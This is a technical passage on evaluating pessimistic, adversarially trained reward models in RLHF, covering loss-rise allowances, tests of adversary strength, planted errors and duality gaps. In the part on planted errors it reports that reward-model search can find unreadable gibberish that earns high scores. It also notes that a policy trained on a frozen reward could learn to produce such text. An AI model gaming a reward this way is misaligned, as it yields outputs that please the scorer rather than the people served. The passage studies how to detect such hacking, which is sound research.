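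Held-out comparisons are better at showing whether the adversary damaged the reward's predictions, which may be worse or better than those of the maximum-likelihood reward. If a's true reward is 0.85, the adversarial reward's loss is about 0.018 nats higher on each new comparison of a with b. If the true reward is 0.44, its loss is about 0.019 nats lower, because the maximum-likelihood reward was too optimistic. Held-out loss can therefore improve even when the adversary is working.

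The interval above includes zero, but this doesn't establish that fit was preserved, because the interval also includes a rise nearly three times the allowance. The tester should choose the largest acceptable rise before the run and accept the result only if the whole interval lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its equivalence bounds in advance and also runs a null test on two samples of the same model. A similar test here would compare two ordinary reward models trained with different random seeds, to show how large a difference arises without an adversary.

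Accuracy is a much weaker measure than loss. In the example, accuracy stays the same because both rewards put a and c above b, and so predict 73 of the 104 choices correctly. Calibration changes, since the adversarial reward predicts that annotators will choose a over b 61 percent of the time, when they did so 70 percent of the time. The average margin of the chosen response over the rejected one also falls, from 0.35 to 0.18.

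These measures help explain a rise in loss. Smaller margins with unchanged accuracy suggest that the adversary moved rewards closer to the baseline's. A fall in accuracy means it reversed the order of some pairs. If margins grow on the training pairs while held-out loss rises, the reward model is probably memorizing labels. All of these should be tracked at every checkpoint, because the adversary responds to a changing policy and may leave the reward set and return before the run ends.

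### What a large rise means

A rise well above the allowance means the adversary has left the reward set. The policy then has to do well under rewards that the data make implausible, and the safest way to do so is to imitate the baseline.

In the example, a very small weight lets the adversary lower the rewards of a and c to the baseline's. Every comparison then has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as predicting choices by coin toss, and the total loss rises by 8.8 nats.

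Ji and colleagues describe the same limit for their own method, which becomes SPIN as the data-fit weight goes to zero. SPIN is an imitation method that trains a model to produce responses like those in a reference dataset. With a very large weight, one round of the method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the preference data with no adversary. A run that has drifted towards imitation may still produce a good model if the baseline's responses are good, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out drift.

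A large rise in training loss can also come from a poor reference. If the maximum-likelihood network memorized its training labels, its training loss may be close to zero, and almost any sensible reward will look much worse. One sign of this is that the adversarial reward's held-out loss is the same as the network's or lower. The remedy is to compare against a reward model that stopped training when its held-out loss was lowest, and to record that this model's training loss isn't the true minimum.

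### What no rise means

An unchanged loss can mean either that the adversary did nothing or that it lowered the reward of responses that the comparisons don't cover.

The preference loss doesn't depend on the reward of a response that no annotator saw, so it would be the same whether the adversary lowered that reward to −10 or left it unchanged. The tester therefore also has to check the rewards of the policy's own responses, which is part of testing the adversary's strength.

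A neural network can't set each reward separately, but it can still assign quite different rewards while fitting the preference data about equally well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On a summarization dataset, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. The study didn't train these models adversarially, so it doesn't show that an adversary would find such differences, but it does show that reward models with similar accuracy can often disagree about which response is best.

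Adversarial fine-tuning usually continues to train on the preference loss, and this extra training can lower the loss enough to hide an increase caused by the adversarial term. The fairest baseline is therefore a copy of the ordinary reward model trained for the same number of extra steps without the adversarial term.

### Choosing the allowance

To make the reward set contain the true reward with high probability, Zhan and colleagues set the allowance to

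ζ = C · log(𝒩(1/N)/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bracketing number 𝒩(1/N) counts the pairs of upper and lower bounds needed to enclose every preference model in the class to within 1/N. For linear reward models, its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor. Nobody knows its value for a large network.

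The formulas for the data-fit weight in Liu et al. and Xu et al. contain a similar quantity, the covering number, along with the factor (1 + e^R)², where R bounds the rewards. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the recommended weight by about 1,600, so the theory would give little practical guidance even if the covering number were known.

Classical statistics gives a usable allowance for small models. The standard confidence set allows log-likelihood to drop by half the chi-square quantile, with one degree of freedom for each free parameter. The example has two free rewards, so 95 percent confidence needs 3.0 nats, and the 2-nat allowance gives about 86 percent. But if we count each of the roughly one billion weights in PET's reward model as a parameter, the allowance becomes about 500 million nats. A reward that scores every response equally has a total loss of only 69,000 nats on 100,000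 comparisons, so the set would exclude almost nothing. The chi-square approximation also depends on regularity conditions that large networks don't meet.

#### Held-out likelihood ratios

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) avoids counting parameters by splitting the data. Here, the method fits a reference reward on one half of the comparisons and measures loss on the other half. The reward set contains every reward whose total loss on the second half exceeds the reference's by at most ln(1/α), which is 3.0 nats for 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05).

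The reference is fixed before anyone looks at the second half of the data, so the likelihood ratio of the reference to the true reward has an expected value of at most 1 on that half. By Markov's inequality, the ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 20. The argument fails if the reference was trained on both halves.

Splitting the data widens the set of plausible rewards. If a won 35 of 50 comparisons in each half, its lowest plausible reward would be 0.12, compared with 0.33 for a 3-nat allowance on all 100. A flexible adversary may also fit the second half much better than the reference does, in which case its log-likelihood can fall far more than 3 nats below its own best fit and still be within the allowance.

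#### Bootstrap refits

Another option is to resample the prompts with replacement, refit the reward model, and measure how much each refit raises the loss on the original data. The 95th percentile of those increases can serve as the allowance. With a sample as small as c's four comparisons, however, resampling gives four wins 32 percent of the time, and the maximum-likelihood reward for c is then infinite. Bounding the rewards keeps the reward finite, but the allowance then depends on the bound.

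With language models, refits may also be too similar to one another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated the outputs that the others scored highest. They attribute this to shared representations, and point out that a worst case over a set computed from the preference pairs covers only the uncertainty from having few pairs. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving's 2022 bootstrap ensembles of language reward models were no better than random sampling at choosing which new comparisons to collect.

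#### Plotting loss against reward

The tester can also save one policy, train an adversary against it at several data-fit weights, and plot the rise in preference loss against the policy's reward. For the 95/5 mixture of a and c, the quadratic approximation gives these values.

| Weight on the summed loss | Rise in loss (nats) | Policy's reward above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
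| 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.108 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.054 | 8.0 | 0.00 |

Halving the weight doubles the reduction in reward and quadruples the loss of fit. The curve is smooth, with no elbow to mark the right allowance, so the plot alone isn't enough to choose one. It does show how much the result depends on the allowance and where the reward falls without any increase in the loss. A reasonable approach is to set the allowance from split data before the run and publish the whole curve with the result.

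### When the true reward is outside the set

All these allowances assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes how annotators choose, and label noise can break this assumption. Suppose a response's true reward is 3 below the baseline's, so careful annotators would prefer it about 5 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random. The response then wins about 14 percent of its comparisons, and its fitted reward is 1.83 below the baseline's instead of 3.

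The true reward now fits the noisy data worse by 0.061 nats per comparison. After 33 comparisons it falls outside a 2-nat reward set, and after 1,000 its total fit is 61 nats worse. More data makes the problem worse, because the set shrinks around the wrong value. With 1,000 comparisons, the lowest reward in the set is about −2.0, so the supposed worst case is about one unit higher than the true reward.

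If the flip rate ε is known, replacing σ(gap) with ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap) in the likelihood means the model includes the true reward again. This is better than widening the allowance, which would have to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Cyclic preferences are harder to repair. If annotators prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each 70 percent of the time, no reward can represent their choices. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and has a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison, while the true probabilities give 0.611. The paired difference in loss between the adversarial and maximum-likelihood rewards could still be zero, because both could fit equally badly. Repeated judgments of the same pair make it possible to compare the predicted probabilities directly with the observed ones.

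Splitting the data doesn't remove this assumption. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) states that universal inference's guarantee requires a correctly specified model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) allows two sources of labels for the same comparison to depend on each other in any way, but each source must follow its own Bradley–Terry model. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) instead lets the adversary change the pairwise preference probabilities directly, within a fixed budget. This removes the need for a reward that explains every choice, but someone still has to choose the budget.

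### PET's unchanged preference loss

Xu and colleagues report in remark A.1 of their appendix that PET's preference loss was "as low as" that of the ordinary reward model. They conclude that PET found the most pessimistic reward among those with low loss. They don't give the two losses, say whether they used training or held-out comparisons, or report an interval.

The conclusion doesn't follow from an unchanged loss. For a fixed policy, the algebra shows that no reward with an equal or lower loss gives that policy a smaller margin over the reference policy. But if the loss is already at its minimum, this result compares the learned reward only with other rewards that minimize the loss. In the three-response example, only the maximum-likelihood reward does, and it isn't pessimistic at all.

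The missing figures matter because a small difference in average loss can add up to a large difference in total loss. Two losses that agree to two decimal places can differ by almost 0.01 nats per comparison, or nearly 1,000 nats over 100,000 comparisons.

PET's data-fit weight of 10 also gives a rough estimate of how much the loss should rise. If the weight multiplies the average loss, a fully trained adversary facing the 95/5 mixture would raise that loss by about 0.024 nats per comparison, enough to see at two decimal places. With the same coverage, a larger dataset would not change this figure. If the weight multiplies the summed loss, the expected rise with 100,000 comparisons is far too small to measure. A real summarization dataset is much more complicated than the example, but if the weight applies to the average loss, an unchanged loss would suggest that the adversary was undertrained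 or was lowering rewards where the data barely constrained them.

PET used a learning rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁸, but there is strong evidence that it changed the rewards that matter to the policy. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the ordinary reward won 7.2 percent of comparisons with human summaries, while one trained on the PET reward won 40.8 percent. The improvement is weaker evidence that the reward became pessimistic, because PET also trained the reward model for another epoch on the preference data. Training a copy of the original reward model for that extra epoch without the adversarial term would show how much of the change in preference loss and win rate came from the adversary.

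## Testing whether the adversary is strong enough

An unchanged preference loss can mean that the adversary did nothing, so the next step is to check the rewards of the policy's own responses. The adversary is too weak if it could lower the current policy's reward much further at the same preference loss but doesn't. Training against a weak adversary is close to ordinary training, even if it produces a good policy.

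The first measurement is the change in the policy's reward advantage over the baseline:

Δ = (E_π[r_adv] − E_base[r_adv]) − (E_π[r_ML] − E_base[r_ML])

Here r_adv is the adversarial reward and r_ML is the maximum-likelihood reward. Both should score the same sampled responses, which removes much of the sampling noise from Δ. In the three-response example, the policy that gives response a 95 percent of the time and response c 5 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.86 under the maximum-likelihood reward and 0.43 under the adversarial reward, so Δ is −0.43.

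A Δ near zero means the adversary has hardly lowered the policy's reward, but a negative Δ doesn't prove that the adversary is strong. Suppose the adversary used its whole 2-nat allowance to lower the reward for c, which this policy produces only 5% of the time. Δ would be −0.12, but the adversary could have reached −0.43 at the same preference loss.

A weak adversary can still reach the best possible Δ against a particular policy. Halving every reward in the example also uses 2.0 nats and gives a Δ of −0.43, which is the lowest any adversary can achieve against this policy, to two decimals. But c still has a higher reward than a, so the next update moves the policy towards c. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement on the policy that scores highest under the adversarial reward. For a policy that always answers c, halving the rewards gives a Δ of −0.55, while a strong adversary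 would reach −2.31.

### Why an adversary may be weak

The simplest cause of a weak adversary is a data-fit weight that is too large. In the quadratic approximation, Δ is inversely proportional to the weight, so ten times the intended weight gives a Δ of −0.04 instead of −0.43. *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning* (Zhou and Qu, 2023) describes the same trade-off for value functions.

Reward updates can also be too few or too small. PET trained its reward model with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate for its PPO policy. Adam-type optimizers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the optimizer stores weights in bfloat16, a step that small leaves a weight of 0.01 unchanged, because neighbouring values there are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. Xu and colleagues list bfloat16 precision but don't say whether the optimizer kept 32-bit copies of the weights. PET's reward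 clearly changed, so at least some updates took effect, but anyone using such a small learning rate should check that the updates aren't lost to rounding.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) trains policies for simulated robots against an adversary called the critic, a pessimistic value function that estimates future reward. The method, ATAC, sets the critic's learning rate to 1,000 times the policy's, which keeps the critic close to its best response to the policy. The paper reports that training still didn't converge sufficiently at these rates on one dataset, where ATAC scored 3.9 and the best competing method scored 38.8. PET, by contrast, updates its reward slowly, which suits its min-max order, in which the policy is optimized in response to the reward. But PET's final reward may then be far from a best response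 to the final policy.

A saturating loss, such as the log-sigmoid in SPAC's experiments, has a similar effect to a small learning rate.

The reward class may also be too restricted. An adversary that can only rescale the maximum-likelihood reward can halve it, but can never rank *a* above *c*. The restriction is less obvious in SPAC, where rewards come from policy updates. The adversary can use only rewards that such an update can express, and small updates keep those rewards small.

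The adversary usually starts as a copy of the maximum-likelihood reward model and inherits its errors. If that model represents a bad response and a good one almost identically, the adversary can't easily lower the bad one's score without also lowering the good one's, and the comparisons that favor the good response then keep both scores up. More training from the same starting point may not fix this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrate the same outputs, which suggests that the problem is common.

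### Training a fresh adversary

The most direct test gives a new adversary every advantage against a policy that no longer changes.

1. Freeze the policy. Sample responses from it and from the baseline, and set half of them aside.
2. Train new reward models to lower the policy's advantage on the other half while fitting the preference data. Start some from the run's adversary, some from the maximum-likelihood reward, and at least one from a different pretrained model. Use a linear reward term even if the original run used a log-sigmoid.
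3. Adjust each model's data-fit weight until its preference loss matches that of the run's adversary.
4. Double the number of training steps until Δ stops falling, then repeat with a larger model.
5. Compute Δ on the responses set aside, and report the lowest value.

Step 3 matters because an adversary allowed a higher loss should reach a lower Δ anyway. Step 5 guards against memorization, since a large model can lower the rewards of the sampled responses without lowering those of the policy's new responses. If the run's adversary had a Δ of −0.12 and a fresh one reaches −0.43 at the same loss, the run's adversary was too weak. The same fresh adversary can later help estimate the duality gap.

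Several of these rules come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. For years, researchers proposed defenses that later attacks broke, often because the original tests had used weak attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises testers to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack doesn't succeed more often, and reports that at least 10 random starts have worked well. It also warns against testing only with the attack used in training, because a model can overfit to that attack. Likewise, a policy can learn to satisfy one weak reward model but remain vulnerable to others that fit the data equally well.

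For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack separately on each example. This rule doesn't carry over directly to the reward game, where a single reward model has to fit all the comparisons, so the tester can't combine the lowest score for each response from different adversaries. In the example, combining the lowest plausible rewards for a and c gives the 95/5 mixture an advantage of 0.32, but no single reward in the 2-nat set gives it an advantage below 0.43.

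### Signs that the adversary's training has failed

An attack may fail because the defense works or because the attack's gradients don't help it find the defense's weaknesses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a major machine learning conference and found that seven relied on the second effect, called obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training, the closest parallel to reward games, trains a classifier against an inner attacker. It held up better, keeping 47 percent accuracy under attack on a standard image dataset, and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

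Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs of a failing attack. Each has a rough equivalent test for a reward adversary. These tests compare rewards at the same preference loss, except when a test changes the data-fit weight.

| Sign in an image classifier | Equivalent in a reward game |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | A briefly trained adversary lowers the policy's advantage more than a fully trained one |
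| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | The harshest model in a pool of ordinary reward models beats the trained adversary |
| An attack with no limit doesn't always succeed | With a data-fit weight of zero, the policy still scores well above the baseline |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Random changes to the reward model's weights find a lower advantage |
| A larger attack budget doesn't help | A smaller data-fit weight doesn't lower the policy's advantage |

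The third row assumes that the policy differs from the baseline in ways the reward model can detect. If it doesn't, even an unlimited adversary can't lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline's.

Passing all five tests doesn't show that an adversary is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, note that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they miss some cases. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a less mechanical approach to thirteen defenses: reading each paper for reasons the defense might still fail, studying the source code, and building attacks to match. For a reward game, this means finding features of the recipe that could hold the adversary back, such as a log-sigmoid or a frozen layer, and removing them from the fresh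 adversary.

One fresh adversary that does much better than the original is enough to show that the original was weak. If ten fresh adversaries fail to do better, this is good evidence that the original was strong, but an eleventh might still succeed.

### Calculating a worst case without training

A fresh adversary can fail for the same reasons as the original, so it helps to have a comparison that needs no adversarial training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) provides one with AdvPO, a method that freezes every layer of the reward model except the last. The frozen layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the features e, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum φᵀe.

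The adversary may choose any last-layer weights φ close enough to the fitted weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The matrix M summarizes the features in the preference data, and b sets the size of the region. The region is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses, which serve as the baseline. The policy's lowest advantage is then

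φ̂ᵀg − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The three-response example is a special case. With one feature for a and one for c, M has diagonal entries 21 and 0.75 and b is 2, so the formula gives the worst case of 0.43 for the 95/5 mixture.

The calculation also gives the weights that reach this minimum:

φ = φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

A tester can load these weights into the reward model, measure its actual preference loss, and adjust b until the loss matches that of the run's adversary. An adversary that can train every layer should do at least as well. If the Δ of the run's adversary is much closer to zero than the calculated Δ, that adversary is too weak.

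For this purpose M needs a change. Zhang and colleagues build it from the features of each response separately, but comparisons reveal only differences. Suppose that in every recorded pair either both responses use bullet points or neither does. The comparisons then reveal nothing about the value of bullet points, yet M counts thousands of examples of them. If the policy uses bullet points more often than the reference responses do, the calculated uncertainty will be far too small. A better choice is the curvature of the preference loss:

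M = Σ p(1 − p)(e_w − e_l)(e_w − e_l)ᵀ

Here e_w and e_l are the features of the winner and the loser, and p is the predicted probability that the winner wins. With this M, setting b = √(2ζ) allows ζ nats in the quadratic approximation. M also needs a small constant added to its diagonal, or the adversary could lower the reward without limit in directions the comparisons never tested.

The region doesn't account for errors in the frozen features. If gibberish and a good answer have the same features, they get the same reward whatever the last-layer weights are. The supporting theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network, and the method drops a constant from its error bound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they use only the last layer and suggest adding intermediate layers. Still, in their experiments, the calculated uncertainty rose as the learned reward moved away from a larger gold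 reward model, so the region captures part of the real error. A strong adversary should at least match the region, and a better one may go well beyond it.

### Planting a known error

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack on deliberately broken models. The equivalent here is to add an error of known size to the reward model and see whether the adversary removes it.

1. Choose a harmless kind of response that annotators rarely compared, such as answers with an unusual sign-off.
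2. Train the starting reward model to overrate it by a set amount while still fitting the comparisons.
3. Start from a policy that writes such responses about 5 percent of the time. The adversary gets no direct signal from responses that the policy never produces.
4. Train the adversary against this policy while holding the policy fixed, and track the reward for the planted responses. Then repeat with the policy training normally.

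In the example, raising c's reward from 1.10 to 3.0 increases the exact preference loss by only 0.9 nats. Suppose the policy is fixed and always answers c. If c's reward stays near 3.0, neither the preference loss nor the adversarial term has much effect. If the reward returns to about 1.10, training on the comparisons has corrected the error, but the adversary has not lowered the reward further. A strong adversary with a 2-nat allowance should lower it to about −1.0. In a full run, the policy would move away from c, and c's reward would settle near 0.44.

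A second planted error, on a well-covered response, helps locate the fault. Raising the reward for a by the same 1.9 increases the preference loss by about 28 nats, so that loss alone should correct the error quickly. If it doesn't, the reward updates are probably too small. For a response with no comparisons, any fall in reward must come from the adversary or from unrelated drift, and a run with a placebo adversary can separate the two.

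Planted errors may be easier to remove than real ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find real ones by using reinforcement learning to search for unreadable text that a reward model scores highly. Against a model ranked first on a public benchmark, two versions of the search produced text with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. Random gibberish averaged only −3.4, so a tester who tried random text would have missed the problem. Length also mattered in one version, where the text scored above 30 at its full 2,048 tokens but below the GPT-5 average when cut to 1,792.

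These texts make good test cases if the policy in the test writes them. A high score for gibberish that the policy never produces doesn't show that the adversary is weak, because lowering that score wouldn't lower the policy's reward. But methods such as PET freeze the reward and then train another policy on it. That policy could produce such text as it learns to raise its reward, so the tester should run the search against the frozen reward.

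### Sweeping the data-fit weight

The tests so far examine one run. A sweep repeats the whole run at several data-fit weights, usually spaced by factors of ten, to check whether the policy changes with the weight as the game's solution does. The table gives the solutions for the three-response example in the quadratic approximation, without a KL penalty.

| Weight on the summed loss | Policy: a / b / c | Rise in loss (nats) | Advantage under its own adversary | Worst case over the 2-nat set |
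|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% / 98% / 0% | 8.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 18% / 81% / 1% | 8.0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.108 | 95% / 0% / 5% | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 78% / 0% / 22% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.01 | 0.97 | −1.21 |

The policy's advantage under its own adversary is highest where the adversary is weakest, so it can't be used to measure success. The last column shows each policy's score against the same reward set, and these scores are highest at the intended weight. For a language model, you can estimate them using fresh adversaries that all have the same allowance.

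The two ends of a sweep also test the code. With the same data and starting model, one round of SPAC at a very large weight should produce nearly the same policy as DPO, and SPAC at a weight of zero should match SPIN. Ji and colleagues averaged the preferred and rejected responses to form SPAC's reference term, but their SPIN runs imitated only the preferred ones, so the two will match only if SPAC also uses the preferred responses as its reference.

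With a weight of 1, SPAC averaged 64.5 across six benchmarks and SPIN averaged 60.6, both after three rounds. DPO averaged 62.0 after one round. This suggests that the SPAC run was at neither extreme, but DPO may also have scored lower because it trained for fewer rounds.

ATAC adds a prediction about the middle of the sweep. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, its policy is at least as good as the policy that collected the data, whatever the data-fit weight. The argument carries over to preference data with a small correction. Suppose the data penalty is measured from its minimum, and the true reward's preference loss is z nats above that minimum. Copying the baseline guarantees the policy a game value of at least zero. The adversary could have chosen the true reward at a penalty of λz, so the policy's true advantage plus λz is at least the value of the game. The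 true advantage is therefore at least −λz.

With two free rewards, as in the example, z averages about 1 nat. The policy might then fall short of the baseline by about 0.11 at a weight of 0.108, but at a weight of 10 the guarantee is useless. If the true rewards are −1.21 for c and 0.85 for a, every policy in the table beats the baseline except the one trained at a weight of 10.

ATAC's experiments followed this pattern. On one simulated robot task, ATAC improved on the data-collecting policy at weights from 0.01 to 10 and failed only at very large ones. A version that didn't subtract the baseline's value improved only within a narrow band of weights. A tester can check for this pattern by comparing each policy in the sweep with the baseline on a held-out measure of quality. A policy that falls below the baseline at a small weight points to failed training or a broken assumption.

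This test assumes that the policy can represent the baseline. ATAC didn't improve on human demonstrations at any weight, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that its policies couldn't reproduce the demonstrators' behavior. On one such dataset, the demonstrators scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. For a language model, the test is cleanest when the baseline is the reference policy's own responses, because the trained policy starts from that model and can reproduce it exactly. Passing is only modest evidence that the adversary is useful, since a policy that only imitates the baseline also passes.

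### When the adversary is too strong

The first two rows of the table show one kind of excessive pessimism, which the large rise in preference loss makes easy to detect.

The other kind doesn't affect the preference loss. Nearly every response a language model writes is new, so a very flexible adversary could give every unseen response, good or bad, the lowest reward its class allows. Raising the data-fit weight wouldn't prevent this.

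In a sweep over the weight, this appears as a policy that stays close to the baseline at every weight and moves away only when the tester switches off the adversarial term. The tester should then run a second sweep, over the reward bound or the adversary's permitted distance from the maximum-likelihood reward. If the policy responds to this limit but not to the weight, the result depends mainly on how far the adversary may lower the rewards of unseen responses. ATAC directly limits the size of the critic's network weights. Cheng and colleagues found this crucial for stable training across all data-fit weights, and more reliable than an ordinary penalty on the network weights.

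Another check is to score responses from a source other than the policy that held-out annotators preferred to the baseline's responses. If their rewards fall as far as those of the policy's responses, the adversary is probably penalizing new text in general.

AdvPO subtracts the rewards of good reference responses, which can reduce excessive pessimism. On a summarization dataset, it won 74 percent of comparisons with a version that lacked the references and lost 17 percent. But good references also help without an adversary. AdvPO led ordinary PPO by 57 percentage points on the same dataset, and by 16 when PPO used the references too.

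Adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward may also make training too pessimistic. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered the win rate of a policy trained on the PET reward from 40.8 to 36.0 percent, which they attribute to excessive pessimism. With the ordinary reward, the same penalty greatly raised the win rate, to 40.2 percent.

However, a stronger adversary than necessary doesn't always produce a worse policy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares medium and high strengths of adversarial training for reward models. This training teaches the model to resist misleading inputs, so it is a different game from the pessimistic one. The high-strength model fitted held-out data worse than an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on it were better and drifted less from the reference policy. Policy quality showed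 no statistically significant difference between the medium and high strengths, so a tester who looked only at the final policies couldn't have told which strength was used.

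## Estimating the duality gap

Fresh adversaries show how far the reward of a fixed policy can still fall. In a solved game, it must also be true that no other policy would score higher on the run's adversarial reward. The duality gap measures both at once. Write A(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_base[r] for the advantage of policy π over the baseline under reward r. In the hard-limit game, the gap of a policy and a reward is

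Gap(π, r) = max over π′ of A(π′, r) − min over r′ in R of A(π, r′)

Subtracting and adding A(π, r) splits the gap into what each player could gain by switching:

- Policy's gain: max over π′ of A(π′, r) − A(π, r)
- Adversary's gain: A(π, r) − min over r′ in R of A(π, r′)

Neither gain can be negative, because each player could keep its current choice. A large policy gain means the policy hasn't finished learning from the current reward, while a large adversary gain means the current reward is far from the policy's worst case.

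In the three-response example with a 2-nat allowance, the saddle-point reward is 0.43 for both a and c.

| Policy | Reward | Policy's gain | Adversary's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% a, 5% c | Saddle point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | Saddle point | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Always c | Saddle point | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Always c | Maximum likelihood | 0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 95% a, 5% c | Maximum likelihood | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

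For always answering c against the saddle-point reward, the gap is the drop from 0.43 to the policy's worst case of −1.21, or 1.64.

The gap is an upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the pessimistic solution. The pessimistic policy scores at least its guaranteed value, 0.43 here, on every reward in the set. The best response to r therefore scores at least 0.43 on r, so the gap is at least 0.43 minus the tested policy's worst-case score. That difference is the policy's shortfall, and game theorists call this kind of shortfall exploitability.

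A large gap doesn't always mean a bad policy, because the gap also depends on the reward. In the last row of the table, the policy is the pessimistic one, and the gap of 0.67 comes entirely from pairing it with the maximum-likelihood reward. If only the policy will be deployed, the tester can replace r in the first term with any reward in the set, and should use the one whose best response scores lowest. In this row, using the saddle-point reward reduces the gap to zero.

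All of these numbers are for an adversary that can search the whole reward set. If the tester confines the adversary to the maximum-likelihood reward, the policy that always answers c has a gap of exactly 0. If the adversary can use only 0.02 nats of its allowance, the gap is 0.23 instead of 2.31. A small gap against a weak adversary is therefore little evidence that training reached the pessimistic solution.

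The weighted game gives different gaps because each player's payoff includes λ · L(r). With λ = 0.108, a policy that always answers c, paired with the saddle-point reward, has a gap of about 5.7 in the quadratic approximation. Under the exact Bradley–Terry likelihood, the gap is infinite unless the rewards are bounded, because each one-unit cut to c's reward lowers the policy's advantage by 1 and adds at most 3 × 0.108 = 0.32 to the penalty. The hard-limit gap is therefore usually easier to interpret, even if the run used a weight.

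### Averaged players and regret

A run produces a sequence of policies π₁, …, π_T and rewards r₁, …, r_T. The average policy π̄ is the uniform mixture of these policies, and the average reward r̄ is the mean of the T reward models' scores. The gap of this averaged pair depends on the players' regrets, which compare what each player achieved with the best single choice in hindsight:

- Policy's regret: max over π of Σ A(π, r_t) − Σ A(π_t, r_t)
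- Adversary's regret: Σ A(π_t, r_t) − min over r in R of Σ A(π_t, r)

The advantage is linear in both players, so Σ A(π, r_t) equals T · A(π, r̄), and Σ A(π_t, r) equals T · A(π̄, r). When we add the two regrets, the middle sums cancel and leave T times the gap:

Gap(π̄, r̄) = (policy's regret + adversary's regret) / T

If the game has a KL or data-fit penalty, the equality becomes "at most", because both penalties are convex. The averaged reward has to be the average of the reward models' scores, because averaging neural network weights generally gives a different function.

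Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, use this split to prove a rate of convergence. In their game, the reward model learns to separate expert responses from the model's own, and the policy learns to close the difference. This is a reward–policy game with a data-fit weight of zero, so its solution is imitation, but the regret argument is the same. After K rounds, the gap of the averaged players is at most a constant times

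(D + B) · R² / √K

R bounds the rewards, D bounds the KL divergence from the expert policy to any policy in the class, and B is a similar bound for the reward player. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the expert policy. Its algorithm solves both optimization problems exactly in each round.

The paper's language-model experiments mostly run for three rounds, which reduces a 1/√K bound only to 58 percent of its one-round value. They compare benchmark scores and don't measure the duality gap. Li and colleagues find that their method's rewards are much smaller than SPIN's, and they connect this with a tighter bound on the gap. However, halving every reward halves the gap without changing the policy, so small rewards are weak evidence that a policy is close to the solution. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers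 the average policy, while practitioners deploy the last one.

Low regret isn't automatic. Suppose the policy alternates between always answering c and always answering a, and the adversary responds to each with the worst reward in the set. The policy's regret averages 1.03 per round, because always answering a would have scored far better. The adversary's regret averages −0.20, because moving second each time lets it do better than any fixed reward could. The averaged pair has a gap of 0.83, and more rounds of the same behavior won't reduce it.

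### Preference games need only one best response

In some alignment games, both players are policies, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer one policy's response to the other's. Each player has the same options, and one player's win is the other's loss. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use this symmetry to simplify the gap to

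Gap(π) = 2 · max over y of [P(y preferred to π) − ½]

The tester needs only the response that beats π most often. If that response wins 60 percent of comparisons, the gap is 0.20. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with a small gap as "only weakly exploitable" in such a game and treats the gap as a certificate of approximate alignment.

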